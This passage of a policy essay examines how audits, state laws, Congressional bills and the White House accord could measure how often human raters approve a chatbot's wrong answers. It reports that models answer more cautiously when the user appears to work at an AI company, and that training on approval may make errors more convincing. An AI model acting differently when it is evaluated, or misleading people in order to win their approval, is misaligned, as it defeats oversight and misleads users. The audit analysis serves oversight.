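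Transluce's own research is another reason to use real conversations. In August 2026 the laboratory reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Evaluators who type their questions from inside a company could therefore see slightly better behavior than the public does. They would avoid this problem by examining answers already sent to ordinary users.

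### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on in early December for the accord's commitments. By December 31 each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

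The companies hire their own auditors, and the pledges are voluntary. The pledges set no date for finishing the audits or publishing the findings, so a company could meet the December 31 deadline just by signing a contract.

The accord leaves the subject of the audits largely open, so companies and auditors will settle it in their contracts. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded pilots as part of meeting its commitments under the accord. If the other companies make similar arrangements, their auditors will mostly look at dangerous or deliberate misbehavior. The dated commitments would not prevent an auditor from measuring a false approval rate, but companies have no obligation to ask for one.

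### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and manage severe risks. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers.

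Neither law requires an outside audit, so the question of who would choose the auditor doesn't arise. Both laws also address much larger harms than a convincing wrong answer about tax. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot could slightly mislead millions of people without coming close to that threshold.

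Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. The law otherwise resembles those in California and New York, so an auditor will presumably check whether a company has followed its own safety framework. The audit would then cover a false approval rate only if the company had promised to measure it. Companies write their own frameworks, so one that feared the figure could leave it out.

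An audit could, however, start with the human reviewers whom developers rely on to catch dangerous behavior. A framework may describe their review as a safeguard, so an auditor could reasonably ask how often they approve something they should have stopped. This false approval rate would cover only a narrow task and wouldn't show how often users accept wrong medical answers. But to measure it, the company would need the same kinds of test items, expert verdicts and counts.

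### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, compares three major proposals by members of Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Outside scrutiny | Effect on the false approval rate |
|---|---|---|
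| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluators embedded in companies, in the version OpenAI backed in September | Sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not require the rate |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | A regulator could request the rate, using hired raters |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Evaluators might be able to measure it, if their mandate were broad enough |

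Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would no longer choose their evaluators, who would work for the government instead of a firm the developer had hired. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could discourage disclosure, since a company facing more lawsuits has more reason to avoid recording its model's mistakes. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by limiting how plaintiffs may use the results of a required audit, but this might also shield a company that had ignored a serious problem.

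Before approving a new model for release, a regulator couldn't study what users believed, because no user would have seen the model's answers yet. It would have to rely on replayed conversations.

A regulator with general authority over evaluations could do more to establish how often models mislead their evaluators than any of the detailed audit duties, because it could require every company to use the same method. But it could also focus entirely on cyberattacks and biological weapons and leave this question unexamined.

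### Assurance levels and what a re-grading audit would need

The most detailed plan for such audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), predates the accord. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that would gain work if developers adopted the plan.

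It has a broader scope than the state laws. One of its four risk categories is unintended behavior by AI systems, including errors that harm users because a system performs unreliably. The executive summary gives false medical information as an example of a failure that developers already need to prevent. A false approval rate fits in this category, because an error that nobody notices is more likely to do harm.

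Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's findings. At lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they accept less without checking it and examine the whole organization. The last column below shows how the levels apply to re-grading.

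| Level | Status | What a re-grading audit could do |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI | Grade a sample of answers that the company draws |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading companies | Draw its own sample, read the raters' instructions and run earlier checkpoints |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Check more of the records behind the sample and the checkpoints |
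| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible, but would rule out significant deception by the company | Establish that the company had not hidden or altered relevant records |

An audit at AAL-1 would improve on anything published so far, but its sample could be unrepresentative. Suppose a company removed a fifth of its conversations before drawing the sample, because they contained uploaded files or came from business accounts. If those conversations held half of the errors that people had approved, the audit would miss that half, and the auditor might never know. AAL-2 is more suitable because the auditor could at least count what the company left out.

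The plan's access terms mostly suit this kind of audit. Auditors would interview staff and see training processes and governance records, in as much depth as the audit's purpose required. A few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another suggestion is to have an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to share. That might work for a reward model's technical details, but not for the answers themselves. An expert who reads only a summary can't judge whether the original would have fooled anyone, and the summarizing model might overlook the same errors.

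Auditors would also define their own measures instead of checking those a company had chosen. This matters because developers have so far chosen to count deception, which leaves out sincere mistakes. Companies would have a structured process for correcting factual errors in the report, but no influence over its conclusions. The public might see a redacted version, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would receive the full one.

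Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A false approval rate would lapse quickly, because each new release makes different errors. Expert grading for a basic audit takes five people about four weeks, so an auditor could keep up with major releases but not every change to a system prompt. A workable compromise would be to grade a small sample after each minor change and run a full audit once or twice a year.

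They also propose a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies. Its inspectors could have new experts re-grade a random sample of the answers each auditor had graded, which might make it harder for a company to find a lenient panel.

To produce the figure under these terms, an auditor's contract would need to include:

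- a random sample of real conversations, drawn by the auditor, with a count of those the company excluded
- the instructions and time limits that the company gives its raters
- a checkpoint from before training on approval, and the computing power to run it
- the right to publish the counts for both versions, whatever they turn out to be

The first would go beyond the published terms of OpenAI's pilots, which concentrate on tests, training runs and internal use. Asking for the checkpoint is no longer unusual, since OpenAI has agreed to let METR and Apollo use some checkpoints. The last item may be the hardest to obtain. Transluce accepted a ban on publishing results about internal models, and an early checkpoint would probably count as one. An auditor under the same ban could report that people approve 60% of a chatbot's errors, but not that the figure had been 45% before the company trained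 the chatbot to please them.
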